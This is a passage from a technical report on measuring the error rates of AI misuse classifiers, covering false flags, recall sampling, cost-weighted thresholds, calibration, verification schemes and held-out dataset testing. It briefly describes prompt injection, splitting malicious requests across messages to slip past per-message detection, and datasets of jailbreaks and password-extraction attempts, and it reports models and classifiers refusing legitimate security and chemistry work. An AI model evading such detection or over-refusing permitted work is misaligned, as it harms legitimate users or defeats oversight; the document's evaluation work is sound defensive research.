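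The 1% must be measured on conversations that the first stage flagged. The benign conversations in that set are the ones that look most like misuse, and the second classifier may misclassify them for the same reasons as the first. A second stage with the 0.3% FPR that Kramár and colleagues measured for Gemini 2.5 Flash on ordinary prompts would leave 15 false flags and a precision of 84%. With Flash's 14.09% FPR on hard negatives, it would leave about 700 false flags and a precision of 10%. A developer who multiplies two FPRs measured on ordinary traffic will expect a precision of 84%, when the true figure may well be closer to 10%.

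Human reviewers could check the flagged conversations instead. At five minutes each, 5,090 conversations would take about 424 hours a day, which is full-time work for 53 people. They would read about 56 benign conversations for each prohibited one. They would also make mistakes, and if they wrongly confirmed only 2% of the benign flags, they would confirm 100 benign conversations and at most 90 prohibited ones. If the second classifier filtered the flags first, reviewers would have only 131 conversations to read, which would take about 11 hours.

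Reviewers may also stop paying attention. Axelsson cites studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills, which suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm when half its warnings are false. No one had run such experiments on intrusion detection at the time, so any such threshold for reviewers of AI conversations is a guess. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies", under which the operator does not respond to each signal as it comes. These policies are meant as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring signals, which makes the detector useless. A provider could similarly wait for several flags on the same account, but this only helps if a benign user who gets one false flag is unlikely to get another.

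### Queries, sessions and users

At an FPR of 0.05% per query, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a session of 50 queries is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)⁵⁰ ≈ 2.5%

Over 1,000 queries, which a programmer might send in a month, it is 39%.

The errors usually aren't independent. A session tends to stay on one subject, so whatever caused one error is likely to come up again. If the classifier takes the earlier conversation as input with each new query, it processes the same misleading passage every time. Errors are also more likely for the minority of users who work in fields where legitimate queries resemble misuse.

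Suppose all the false flags fall on the 1% of users who work in security, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of their queries. The average across all users is still 0.05% per query. Only 0.9% of 50-query sessions now contain a false flag, compared with 2.5% if false flags were independent across queries. But a security worker has a 92% chance of being wrongly flagged in any one session, and everyone else has no chance. Assuming independence therefore overstates how many people are wrongly flagged and badly understates how often it happens to them. A tester can avoid the assumption by grouping the test data by session and by user, then counting how many of each have a false flag.

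Prevalence and recall also change with the unit, so prevalence, recall and the false positive rate must all be measured in the same unit when used in Bayes' rule. OpenAI estimated that around 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, seven times the share of messages that do. Suppose a classifier with the error rates of the running example, measured per message, had to find these messages. Using the prevalence per message gives a precision of 15%, while using the prevalence per user would wrongly give 56%.

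To measure recall, the tester has to decide what counts as a miss. Axelsson called this the "unit of analysis" problem: how much data must a detector examine before one can say it missed an intrusion? If a user spreads an attack over 20 messages and the classifier flags only the last, it has missed 19 messages but caught the conversation, perhaps after the user already had the help they wanted. The tester has to count per conversation or per account when misuse shows only across several messages, as it did when an Iranian actor split phishing work into harmless-looking requests. OpenAI is working on signals that show across messages for self-harm and harm to others, and says it may explore similar methods for biology and cyber safety.

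### How many benign items a test needs

Suppose a tester runs the classifier on n benign items and it flags none of them. If its true FPR is p and the items are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 3/n. To show that it is below 0.05%, the test needs about 6,000 items without a single false positive. A clean test of 500 items, which might look thorough, only shows that the FPR is below 0.6%. On the example service, 0.6% would mean 60,000 false flags a day.

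If the classifier does make mistakes, the test has to be larger:

| False positives found | Benign items needed to show an FPR below 0.05% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 12,600 |
| 5 | 21,000 |

Testers should fix the sample size before the test starts, since anyone who keeps adding items until the result looks good will eventually get a passing result by luck. The sample should also exceed the minimum, because even a classifier with a true FPR of 0.01%, a fifth of the allowed rate, has only a 55% chance of classifying 6,000 items without an error.

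Showing that a rate is below a limit takes less data than estimating the rate. To estimate an FPR of 0.05% to within about a fifth of its value, a tester needs roughly 100 false positives, which takes about 200,000 benign items. Experts need to read only the flagged items closely, which keeps the work manageable. At an FPR of 0.0009%, half of the example service's flags would be correct. Showing that the FPR is no higher than that would take more than 330,000 benign items with no false positives.

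These numbers assume independent items, but test sets often contain many queries from the same people. A rough correction divides the number of queries by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of queries per user and ρ measures how strongly errors on one user's queries are correlated, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical results. With 6,000 queries from 120 users and a ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 10.8. The test is then equivalent to about 556 independent queries, and a result with no false positives shows only that the FPR is below about 0.54%. The tester can't estimate ρ from a test with no errors, so it has to come from other data. A more cautious method is to count users instead of queries. If none of the 120 users gets a false flag, fewer than 2.5% of all users would get one over a similar number of queries.

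Copies of the same text also make an error rate look more certain than it is. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. About two thirds of the 5,000 test records were texts inside one of five fixed wrappers, and nearly all of those texts also appeared elsewhere in the set. They counted at most 1,286 independent units. When they recalculated the uncertainty by resampling whole groups of related records, the 95% interval for one component's FPR widened from 5.0–7.4% to 4.0–8.2%. Yan used a similar method for the security instructions for Claude Code, resampling whole repositories because one programmer's instructions tend to resemble each other.

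Testers need a separate sample of prohibited items to measure recall. If a classifier catches 90 of 100 independent attacks, the 95% interval for its recall runs from about 83% to 94%. A sample of 100 rewordings of five attacks would provide much less information.

### Estimating recall from live traffic

A test set of known attacks measures recall only on those attacks. Measuring the share of real misuse that the classifier catches requires finding the prohibited conversations it missed. Finding 100 prohibited conversations on the example service by random sampling would mean labelling a whole day's traffic.

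Sampling by score band makes better use of the labels. The tester divides the traffic by classifier score, labels a random sample from each band, and takes a larger fraction of the bands where misuse is likely. Each prohibited item then counts as many times as there are conversations in its band for each one labelled. This weighting removes the distortion that the uneven sampling introduced. For one day of the example service the result might look like this:

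| Score band | Conversations | Labelled | Weight | Prohibited found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,090 | 1,018 | 5 | 18 | 90 |
| Just below the threshold | 50,000 | 5,000 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Low | 9,944,910 | 5,000 | 1,989 | 0 | 0 |

Estimated recall is 90 / (90 + 10 + 0), or 90%. That happens to be the true value, but the sample is weak evidence for it. If the labellers had found one prohibited conversation in the low band, it would have counted as 1,989 misses and estimated recall would have dropped to 4%. They found none, but by the 3/n rule up to 0.06% of the low band could still be prohibited. That is about 6,000 conversations, which would put recall at 1.5%.

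Leaving out the low band because labelling it turns up almost nothing means assuming that the classifier never gives a prohibited conversation a low score. Whether that is true is one of the main things the tester needs to find out.

Yan's study shows the effect in real data, with much smaller weights. The estimated recall of 67% implies that the model wrongly dismissed about six of the instructions sampled from the largest group. If it had wrongly dismissed four, the estimate would have been about 75%.

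Stratified sampling works well when misuse is less rare. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) studies a model that finds passages about wages. In its simulation, drawing 60 passages from each of ten score bands instead of sampling at random reduced the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. Pinterest uses a related method every day to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Most content on Pinterest gets a low risk score, so without some adjustment, fewer than 200 of 10,000 sampled items would fall in each of the higher bands (*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, 2026).

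Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the adjustment in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Pinterest makes an item's chance of selection proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score, with a small constant to keep every item's chance above zero. The resulting samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. In a simulation, weighting by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but weighting by its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times wider than weighting by the score itself, because a few items with huge weights dominated the result. Dobi and colleagues have experts review the positives that most influence an estimate before accepting a sudden rise as real.

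Even with a good sampling scheme, the example service does not have enough labels. To show that the low band holds fewer than 10 prohibited conversations, the tester would have to label about 3 million conversations from that band and find none that are prohibited. Only a language model could label that many. Dobi and colleagues point out that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a labelling model with an FPR of 0.1% produces about as many false positives as true ones. In the low band, the same FPR would produce about 3,000 positives, nearly all of them false, but few enough for experts to read. The more serious weakness is that the model might miss the same prohibited conversations as the classifier.

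Combining data from several periods also helps. *Counting the Uncounted* checks reports that a keyword filter had passed over and pools the results across all years, since a single observation can change a rate based on a handful of positives severalfold. For a misuse classifier, pooling is safe only while the classifier and malicious users' behaviour stay roughly the same.

Another option is to cap the largest weights. *PinSieve* (2026) does this when estimating the miss rate of a production system that sorts content by quality. It audits some of the items that the system passed automatically and weights each audited item by the inverse of its chance of being audited. The cap makes the estimate steadier but tends to lower it, because the largest weights belong to the items that the system passed with the most confidence. A tester who uses a cap should also report the result without it.

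### Counting referrals

These calculations are for classifiers that either flag or pass each item, but many systems can also refer an item to a reviewer. Whoever calculates the FPR then has to decide whether a referral counts as a flag.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş show how much can depend on this. Their defence can allow a request, refer it to a person or deny it. They ran it on 3,479 malicious and 1,521 benign records. In the version without an automated reviewer, one run supports two very different descriptions:

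| | Referrals count as flags | Only denials count |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 11.70% | 1.51% |
| Recall | 94.77% | 0.80% |

Anyone who quoted the recall from the first column with the FPR from the second would describe a system that does not exist. Neither column shows that, of the 5,000 requests, the defence referred 68.5% to a human and denied only 51. Few services could review that many requests by hand.

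All 23 of the wrongful denials behind the 1.51% came from a component meant to check outputs, which the system had mistakenly run on the start of each input. The figure therefore had little to do with the detector. The component mostly reacted to words such as "password" and denied, for example, a question about how to reset a forgotten password.

The researchers then added a language model to review some of the referred requests. The share going to humans fell to 38.6%, and the precision of denials rose from 54.90% to 95.33%. The FPR and recall in the first column did not change, because the model only turned referrals into denials, and both count as flags in that column. But the share of benign requests that the system denied without human involvement rose from 1.51% to 4.73%. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend publishing the number of items with each outcome, the referral rate and the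 precision of denials alongside the usual error rates.

An evaluation of a cascade also needs two rates, as Cunningham and colleagues reported for theirs. The share of traffic that the first stage escalates determines the computing bill, and the share that the whole system refuses determines how many users get a refusal.

The 95.33% also depends on about 70% of the test records being malicious. If the recall and false positive rate for denials stayed the same but 1 in 100,000 records were malicious, only about one denial in 11,000 would be correct.

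## Weighing the harm to benign users and setting the threshold

The false positive rate (FPR) is the same whether a wrongly flagged user waits two seconds or loses their account. To set a threshold, a provider has to estimate how much each kind of mistake harms the benign user, and compare that with the harm that results from helping someone who means to do harm.

### What a wrongful flag costs

The mildest harm is delay. If a second check paused 5% of 10 million daily conversations for two seconds each, the delays would total about 278 hours a day, but nobody would lose more than a moment. A pause does more harm when an AI agent is working unattended, because the task may sit idle until the user returns. Switching to a weaker model does little harm if that model can do the job, and about as much as a refusal if it can't.

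Refusals can leave security problems unfixed. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He adds that the older model Claude offers in such cases also resists security work. He finished the job with open-weight models such as GLM 5.3, which confirmed the flaw and helped him fix it. This is one angry engineer's account, and it doesn't establish whether a classifier or the model's training caused the refusal. But a product stays vulnerable while its owner looks for another tool, and counting refusals doesn't measure how long that lasts or what harm results.

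The worst documented outcomes come from older systems that scan images. The New York Times reported in 2022 on a San Francisco father who had photographed his young son's swollen genitals the year before because a nurse asked for pictures ahead of a video appointment. Google's systems flagged the pictures as child sexual abuse material, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police found no crime, but Google did not restore the account, and he lost his email, photographs and phone number. A provider can't withdraw a police investigation as it can a refusal, which takes seconds to reverse.

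When a ban involves research, it can be impossible to tell whether the ban was a mistake. If the scientists behind the chikungunya grant application were working on a vaccine, Anthropic's ban took a research tool away from them and may have delayed the vaccine.

*How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (Bursztein, 2018) recommends warnings inside the product, appeals, and human review when the stakes are high and the classifier is unsure. It also recommends telling users why the system blocked something, as Gmail does with a banner on each spam message. An explanation lets a benign user rephrase or appeal, but for requests about weapons or cyberattacks it could also help an attacker rephrase.

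### Chemists and the average user

Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical-weapons classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 Claude conversations they sampled. The same classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions written by specialists. A chemist working on problems like GPQA's could expect a false flag on about one question in four. If such questions made up one in 1,000 requests, they would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the average false-flag rate.

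Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry. Telling a difficult harmless question from a dangerous one can take more expertise than a small model has. In their scaling experiment, larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless questions from both exams at the same level of robustness. They conclude that the problem comes mainly from limited capability and should shrink as models improve.

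The result is encouraging, but the comparison fixed robustness at 20%, while the complete system blocked over 95% of the attacks in its main test. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many false positives a larger classifier would produce at a setting strict enough to deploy. Larger classifiers also cost more to run.

Exam questions are an imperfect model of what chemists ask, so Sharma and colleagues also tested 1,000 chemistry queries from WildChat. Claude itself refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. The people blocked may only have been asking about homework or cleaning products.

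Better training data can reduce this harm without a larger model. In early experiments, the developers looked for harmless topics that the classifier flagged too often, added them to the written list of permitted content, and retrained the classifier. This reduced false positives, but the method depends on someone noticing which topics the classifier handles badly.

### Measuring harm by group

A tester can find such topics by dividing the benign test items into groups, often called slices, and reporting an FPR for each. Profession is the most informative way to divide them. To get items from different professions, a tester can recruit toxicologists, penetration testers and emergency doctors, and ask them for requests they would send at work. Providers usually don't know the professions of users in live traffic, but topic and language are workable substitutes.

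A tester needs about 2,300 benign items in each slice to detect reliably that one has an FPR of 2% and another 1%. A tester who compares 40 slices at the usual 5% significance level should also expect about two apparent differences by chance, and so should confirm any surprising difference on a second sample.

Small differences in how people write a request can affect whether it is refused as much as the subject does. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) tested how often AI models refused chemistry requests when the same molecule appeared in different notations. For compounds restricted in sport, models refused about 15 percentage points more often when the request used a CAS registry number, a standard catalogue number, than when it used SMILES, a text code for the structure. For chemical-warfare agents, they refused about 7 points less often with CAS numbers. These were refusals by the models themselves,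 but a classifier could have the same weakness, and a chemist who uses catalogue numbers could be blocked more often than a colleague without knowing why. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guard models, which are general classifiers that label prompts or answers safe or unsafe, also changed their scores when a text was paraphrased. Smaller models were less consistent.

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts in English and Chinese, and 17 of them had higher F1 scores on the Chinese prompts. F1 combines precision and recall, and it rises with the share of unsafe prompts in a test set, so a different mix in the two languages could produce part of the gap. F1 also doesn't show whether Chinese speakers get fewer false flags. To find that out, a tester needs the false positive rate in each language, preferably on translations of the same requests. Good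 results in Chinese are also weak evidence of how well the models work in languages with much less training text.

The best-known evidence of dialect bias comes from hate speech detection. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that classifiers trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The bias was already in the labels, and annotators called fewer of these tweets offensive when the researchers told them the dialect. The size of the effect may not carry over to weapons and cyberattacks, but biased labels would hide the problem in any domain.

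Several public test sets measure over-refusal, the tendency to reject harmless requests that look harmful. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Many of the safe prompts are built around an alarming word, as in a question about killing a computer process. OR-Bench has about 80,000 prompts written and screened by language models. PHTest is a similar set, with questions such as how to kill a mosquito.

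Results on one of these sets are a poor predictor of results on another. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing guard models with their own in *Safety Reconstructed*. WildGuard had the best F1 on XSTest, at 94.55%, but it wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, while Llama Guard 3 flagged only about 5%. The largest ShieldGemma model flagged about 2%, but its F1 on XSTest was only 41.22%, so it may have passed the harmless prompts mainly because it rarely flags anything at the threshold used.

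Even a model's tendency to over-flag can vary between studies. Wu and colleagues found that ShieldGemma models wrongly flagged safe text much more often than they missed unsafe text, but Lek and colleagues found that the smallest ShieldGemma model flagged only 2.5% of the prompts in PHTest. Differences in the prompts, instructions or threshold could explain this. A published over-refusal score therefore describes a model only at the setting and on the test set used.

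These sets are also limited as tests of misuse classifiers because their typical prompt is a short everyday question with a frightening word in it, which tests whether a classifier reacts to vocabulary. Lek and colleagues found that the phrase "credit card details" made several guard models nearly certain that a request was harmful, even when it was about a fictional character. A classifier can learn to ignore such words and still wrongly flag a 40-page protocol from a virology laboratory. Developers also use the public sets for tuning. Sharma and colleagues used OR-Bench to choose their thresholds, so a low false positive rate on OR-Bench would not be independent evidence about their system.

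### The threshold rule

Suppose a request has probability p of being prohibited. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a miss. If the system flags the request, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, because the flag does harm only if the request is benign. If the system passes it, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

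p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If acting against a benign user is as bad as missing a harmful one, the system should act when the probability of harmful intent is above 50%. That threshold drops to 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad.

Different actions need different thresholds because their false positives do different amounts of harm. Suppose missing a case of misuse is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary fallback and just as bad as a wrongful ban. If either action would prevent the misuse, a fallback is justified when the probability of misuse is above about 0.1%, and a ban only when it is above 50%. A provider that uses one threshold for both will either ban too many people or trigger too few fallbacks.

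The rule assumes that correct decisions cause no harm and that a flag completely prevents the harm it targets. If a blocked user can get the same help from another model, C_FN should include only the harm that the flag prevents, which raises the threshold. The provider also has to assign numbers to harms that nobody can measure well, though writing those numbers down at least lets other people dispute them.

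Which kind of error is worse depends on the system, as Bursztein shows with two examples from Google. In account recovery, letting a hacker in is so serious that Google accepts turning away more legitimate owners. Gmail's spam filter instead accepts more missed spam, because losing a good email is worse than spending a moment deleting spam. In 2018, the filter sent 0.05% of good email to the spam folder and let 0.1% of spam through.

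### When a score is not a probability

The rule requires p to be a real probability. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the requests it scores at 0.8 are in fact prohibited. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts decisions into bands by the classifier's confidence, then compares average confidence with accuracy in each band:

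ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of decisions in band b and N is the total. A band with 95% average confidence and 80% accuracy has a gap of 15 percentage points. ECE averages these gaps, weighting each by its band's share of the decisions.

Guard models have generally done badly on this measure. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on 12 datasets. The best average ECE was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for answers, and several models gave most of their decisions a confidence above 90%. A model can classify well even when its confidence scores are of little use. WildGuard, for example, had an F1 of 92.8% on prompts that used jailbreaks, but an ECE of 34.9%.

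Newer designs can be better calibrated. Lek and colleagues trained a guard model to choose the label, safe or unsafe, that better explains the whole text, and reported an average ECE of 8.75%, against 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, a strong competitor. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a label-only guard with an ECE of 4.3%. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw score by a constant chosen on held-out data, reduced this to 1.5%.

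The same paper found that 99.8% of the scores from a guard that reasons before answering were almost exactly 0 or 1, which leaves no useful range in which to move the threshold. At an FPR of 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. Temperature scaling would not solve this, because it changes the scores without changing their order.

Good calibration on a test set also doesn't carry over to live traffic, where misuse is much rarer. Lek and colleagues assume that safe and unsafe texts are equally common when they convert their score into a probability. On such a balanced set, a calibrated score of 0.9 means the odds are 9 to 1 that a request is prohibited. If only 1 in 100,000 live requests is prohibited, those odds shrink by a factor of about 100,000, and the probability falls to about 0.009%. A low ECE on live traffic could be equally misleading, because a classifier that gave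 every request a score of 0.001% would be perfectly calibrated at this prevalence but detect nothing.

On unfamiliar data, a classifier's scores may rank cases more reliably than they estimate probabilities. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that predict whether a guard model's decision is right. The best pairing had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 21% on unseen datasets, but the models still ranked correct decisions above incorrect ones fairly well. Choosing a threshold from measured error rates is therefore safer than treating the score as a probability.

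Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can flag benign requests more often in some groups than in others. Security questions, for example, include a larger share of prohibited requests than cooking questions do, so they get higher scores on average. A single threshold will then usually flag a larger share of the benign security questions.

### Google DeepMind's 50, 5 and 2

Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds from error rates. They minimised a weighted average with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses and 2 for false positives on hard negatives. They wanted the classifier almost never to flag ordinary prompts, but considered an occasional false flag on a hard negative acceptable. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average error rates on these three kinds of test data were about 0.5%, 11.5% and 16.9%, which gives

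(50 × 0.5% + 5 × 11.5% + 2 × 16.9%) / 57 ≈ 2.04%

The weights seem to make a false positive ten times as important as a miss. But they apply to rates, and each rate is a share of a different group. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, one percentage point of FPR affects about 100,000 times as many requests as one percentage point of missed attacks. To find the value placed on a single mistake, set the weighted rates equal to the expected costs, with π for prevalence:

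C_FN / C_FP = (5 / 50) × (1 − π) / π

| Prevalence | Cost of one miss, in false flags on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the weights treat one miss as about 10,000 times as bad as one false flag, so the threshold for acting is a probability of 0.01%. On a score calibrated to a balanced test set, the same threshold is 50 / (50 + 5), or about 0.91. It can therefore look permissive or strict depending on which scale someone quotes.

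The table also shows that if misuse becomes ten times rarer, fixed weights imply that each miss is ten times worse, although its harm has not changed. A provider that knows roughly how harmful a miss is should recalculate the weights when its estimate of prevalence changes.

The weight of 2 is even harder to interpret, because whether it undervalues security workers depends on the share of benign traffic that is hard negatives. If that share is 10%, each wrongly flagged security question counts about a third as much as a wrongly flagged ordinary prompt, but at 1% it counts about four times as much. The two count equally at about 3.8%.

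In these experiments the weight of 2 did not affect the thresholds, because the validation data used to set them contained ordinary prompts and short attacks but no hard negatives. The weight mattered only later, when Kramár and colleagues compared finished classifiers. The probe they selected wrongly flagged 6.71% of short security questions, and its threshold would have been the same even if that figure had been 60%. A tester who wants to protect a group of benign users has to include that group's requests in the data used to set the threshold.

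Kramár and colleagues had first given misses a weight of 1. They raised it to 5 because the lower weight led to extremely high miss rates, and they published both sets of results. For the design they selected, the change had these effects:

| Error | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Short security questions flagged | 2.01% | 6.71% |
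| Longer security conversations flagged | 1.64% | 11.48% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 39.38% | 26.25% |

Halving the misses on short attacks more than tripled the false flags on short security questions. A team making a deployment decision should agree on how to weigh misses against false flags before it sees the results, because otherwise it could justify almost any threshold. Setting the weights afterward is understandable in research.

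Sharma and colleagues set limits instead of explicitly weighting misses against false flags. They chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while adding no more than 0.5 percentage points to refusals on multi-turn WildChat queries, with looser limits of 5% for single-turn queries and 5 percentage points for OR-Bench. Limits are easier to explain than weights, but they still imply a relative weight for misses and false flags. If attack prevalence is 1 in 100,000 and one more percentage point of FPR would catch ten more percentage points of attacks, stopping at the limit means treating a miss as no worse than about 10,000 false flags.

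### When false positives also cost safety

The argument for tolerating many false positives is that a miss could do severe harm. A biological attack could kill large numbers of people and can't be undone, while most wrongly refused users can try again or go elsewhere. Even if only one miss in a million led to such an attack, the average harm per miss would still be large. An early prototype by Sharma and colleagues, built to favour robustness, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. They called such rates impractical, and later versions refused far less. However, a provider could defend a similar rate for a narrow set of weapons questions that few people need to ask.

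The opposing argument is that false positives also harm security. techtipsy argues that criminals can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, while people who fix software have to ask for approval. If that is right, flagging a user prevents less harm than it appears, because attackers can switch to other models. It also does more harm than the number of refusals suggests, because some benign users were about to fix a flaw or develop a treatment.

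Given these weights, that second effect can matter even if it is small. In the example service, wrongful flags outnumber correct ones by about 56 to 1. If more than about one in 56 wrongful flags caused as much damage as the average correct flag prevented, the classifier would do more harm than good. At the threshold itself, the tolerable share is much smaller. Someone who considers one miss as bad as 10,000 wrongful flags is assuming that fewer than one wrongful flag in 10,000 leads to harm comparable to a miss.

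That assumption is easier to defend for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. Few people need detailed help with the most dangerous pathogens, and a successful attack could be far worse than a delayed experiment. In security, many defenders need to reproduce the exploits that attackers use. A single exploit usually does limited damage, and leaving a flaw unpatched can do just as much. A provider therefore has good reason to set a low threshold for a short list of biological requests and a higher one for most security work. Broad biology classifiers are harder to justify, because they also affect people who develop vaccines and treatments.

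### Verified access and its burdens

A provider can avoid part of this trade-off by learning more about its users. If verified security workers have a tenth of the ordinary odds of misuse, and a missed case does the same harm, the balanced-set threshold rises from 0.91 to 0.99 for them. The classifier then flags fewer of their requests, while the threshold for everyone else stays the same. The gain is smaller if a skilled insider could do more damage, and attackers may try to steal verified accounts.

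Anthropic runs such a scheme for security work, the Cyber Verification Program. Organisations apply once and choose which members get access. Independent researchers, software maintainers and bug hunters can apply as individuals, but only for "Defense" access, not "Red Team" access. Applicants must describe their security work and attest to their existing security controls.

Flagged users may also have to prove who they are. Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards, and may ask for a live selfie. It does not accept photocopies, digital identity cards or student cards. A contractor, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them there when necessary, for example to review an appeal. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the data can include a template of the user's facial geometry.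 Someone who wanted help with a one-line fix may reasonably decide this is too much to hand over.

Enrolment can also mean giving up confidentiality. Anthropic requires data retention so that it can monitor for cyber misuse, which is a problem for firms that have promised clients not to store their code with outsiders. Anthropic describes an exception for organisations that already have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models, but its application form, *Cyber Use Case*, lists organisations with zero data retention as currently ineligible. Firms with the strictest confidentiality rules would have to ask which is correct. People who use Claude through another company's product also depend on whether that platform takes part, and not all do.

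Approving users doesn't eliminate false positives. Anthropic expects to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and says approved users may still find legitimate work blocked. Models with restricted availability can reduce false positives further. *onepot-Bench 0* attributes the low refusal rate of one such model, GPT-Rosalind, to its lowered guardrails.

How much a verification scheme helps depends mostly on how many people complete it. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of benign security requests, and verification cuts this to 1% for verified users. If 40% of benign security workers apply and the provider approves 80% of them, 32% of the group gets the lower rate. If everyone in the group sends the same number of requests, the average falls only to about 3.7%. Students, freelancers and people who rarely do security work are the least likely to apply, and they would still face the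 5% rate. A provider should report the false positive rate for verified and unverified users separately, along with the share of eligible applicants it turned away and how long the others waited.

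## Testing on traffic unlike the training data

A classifier keeps the error rates it had in testing only if live traffic resembles the test data. Live traffic often differs because users paste in longer documents, write in other languages, or reach the model through a coding agent that didn't exist when the developers collected their examples. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift. Testers can't collect future traffic, but they can keep some kinds of data out of training and measure how well the classifier handles them.

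### How a random split flatters a classifier

Developers usually test a classifier by pooling all their labelled examples, setting aside a random fifth and training on the rest. In five-fold cross-validation they do this five times, with a different fifth each time, so every example is tested once. This works if live traffic resembles the pool. But a random split puts examples from every source in both the training and test sets, so a classifier can score well by recognising the source rather than the user's intent.

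Suppose a developer has a language model write 10,000 prohibited requests and takes 10,000 benign ones from chat logs. The synthetic requests are complete sentences without typing errors, while many of the real ones are fragments. A classifier that treats tidy prose as a sign of misuse will do very well on a random test split, because the prohibited and benign test items differ in the same way. Once deployed, it will flag a security analyst who writes carefully and miss an attacker who types in a hurry. A rule that works only because of how someone assembled the data is called a dataset shortcut.

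Misuse data is especially prone to shortcuts because real examples are so rare that developers often take prohibited and benign items from different sources. Benchmarks can have the same weakness. For *TRACE*, Wu and colleagues took unsafe prompts from a safety benchmark called S-Eval and safe ones from WildChat, which contains prompts written by real users. A guard model could earn part of its score on those prompts by distinguishing test questions from ordinary chat.

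### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Leave-one-dataset-out testing holds back a whole source instead of a random sample. The procedure has six steps.

1. Record where every item came from. Items count as one source if they share a template, a generating model with the same instructions, or a team of writers.
2. Remove items that appear in more than one source, since a copy left in training would give away the answer.
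3. Set one source aside, then train the classifier and choose its threshold on the others.
4. Measure the classifier's errors on the source that was set aside.
5. Put that source back, set aside the next one, and start again with a new classifier.
6. Report the error rate for every source beside the rate from a random split.

With 17 sources, this takes 17 training runs. Each run takes minutes for a simple probe, but fine-tuning a language model 17 times could be impractical. The provider will normally deploy a classifier trained on all the sources, which none of the 17 runs produced. The method therefore tests how well the training data and procedure generalise, and the final classifier still needs its own test.

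*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied the method to 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and instructions planted in emails or the output of software tools. The benign ones included general questions and business emails from Enron. Fomin merged two password datasets that used the same system prompt, which left 17 datasets to hold out. The main classifier was a linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

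The main measure was AUC (also called AUROC), the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random benign one. The probe's AUC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Probes on three other models also had AUCs above 0.99 in cross-validation, which fell by 8.0, 15.4 and 16.5 points in leave-one-dataset-out testing.

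Six of the datasets came with an official test split, which allows a comparison for each one:

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with it held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, hijacked instructions and benign prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play and benign prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
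| Enron | Benign business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | Attempts to override instructions, and benign prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Context manipulation and benign prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

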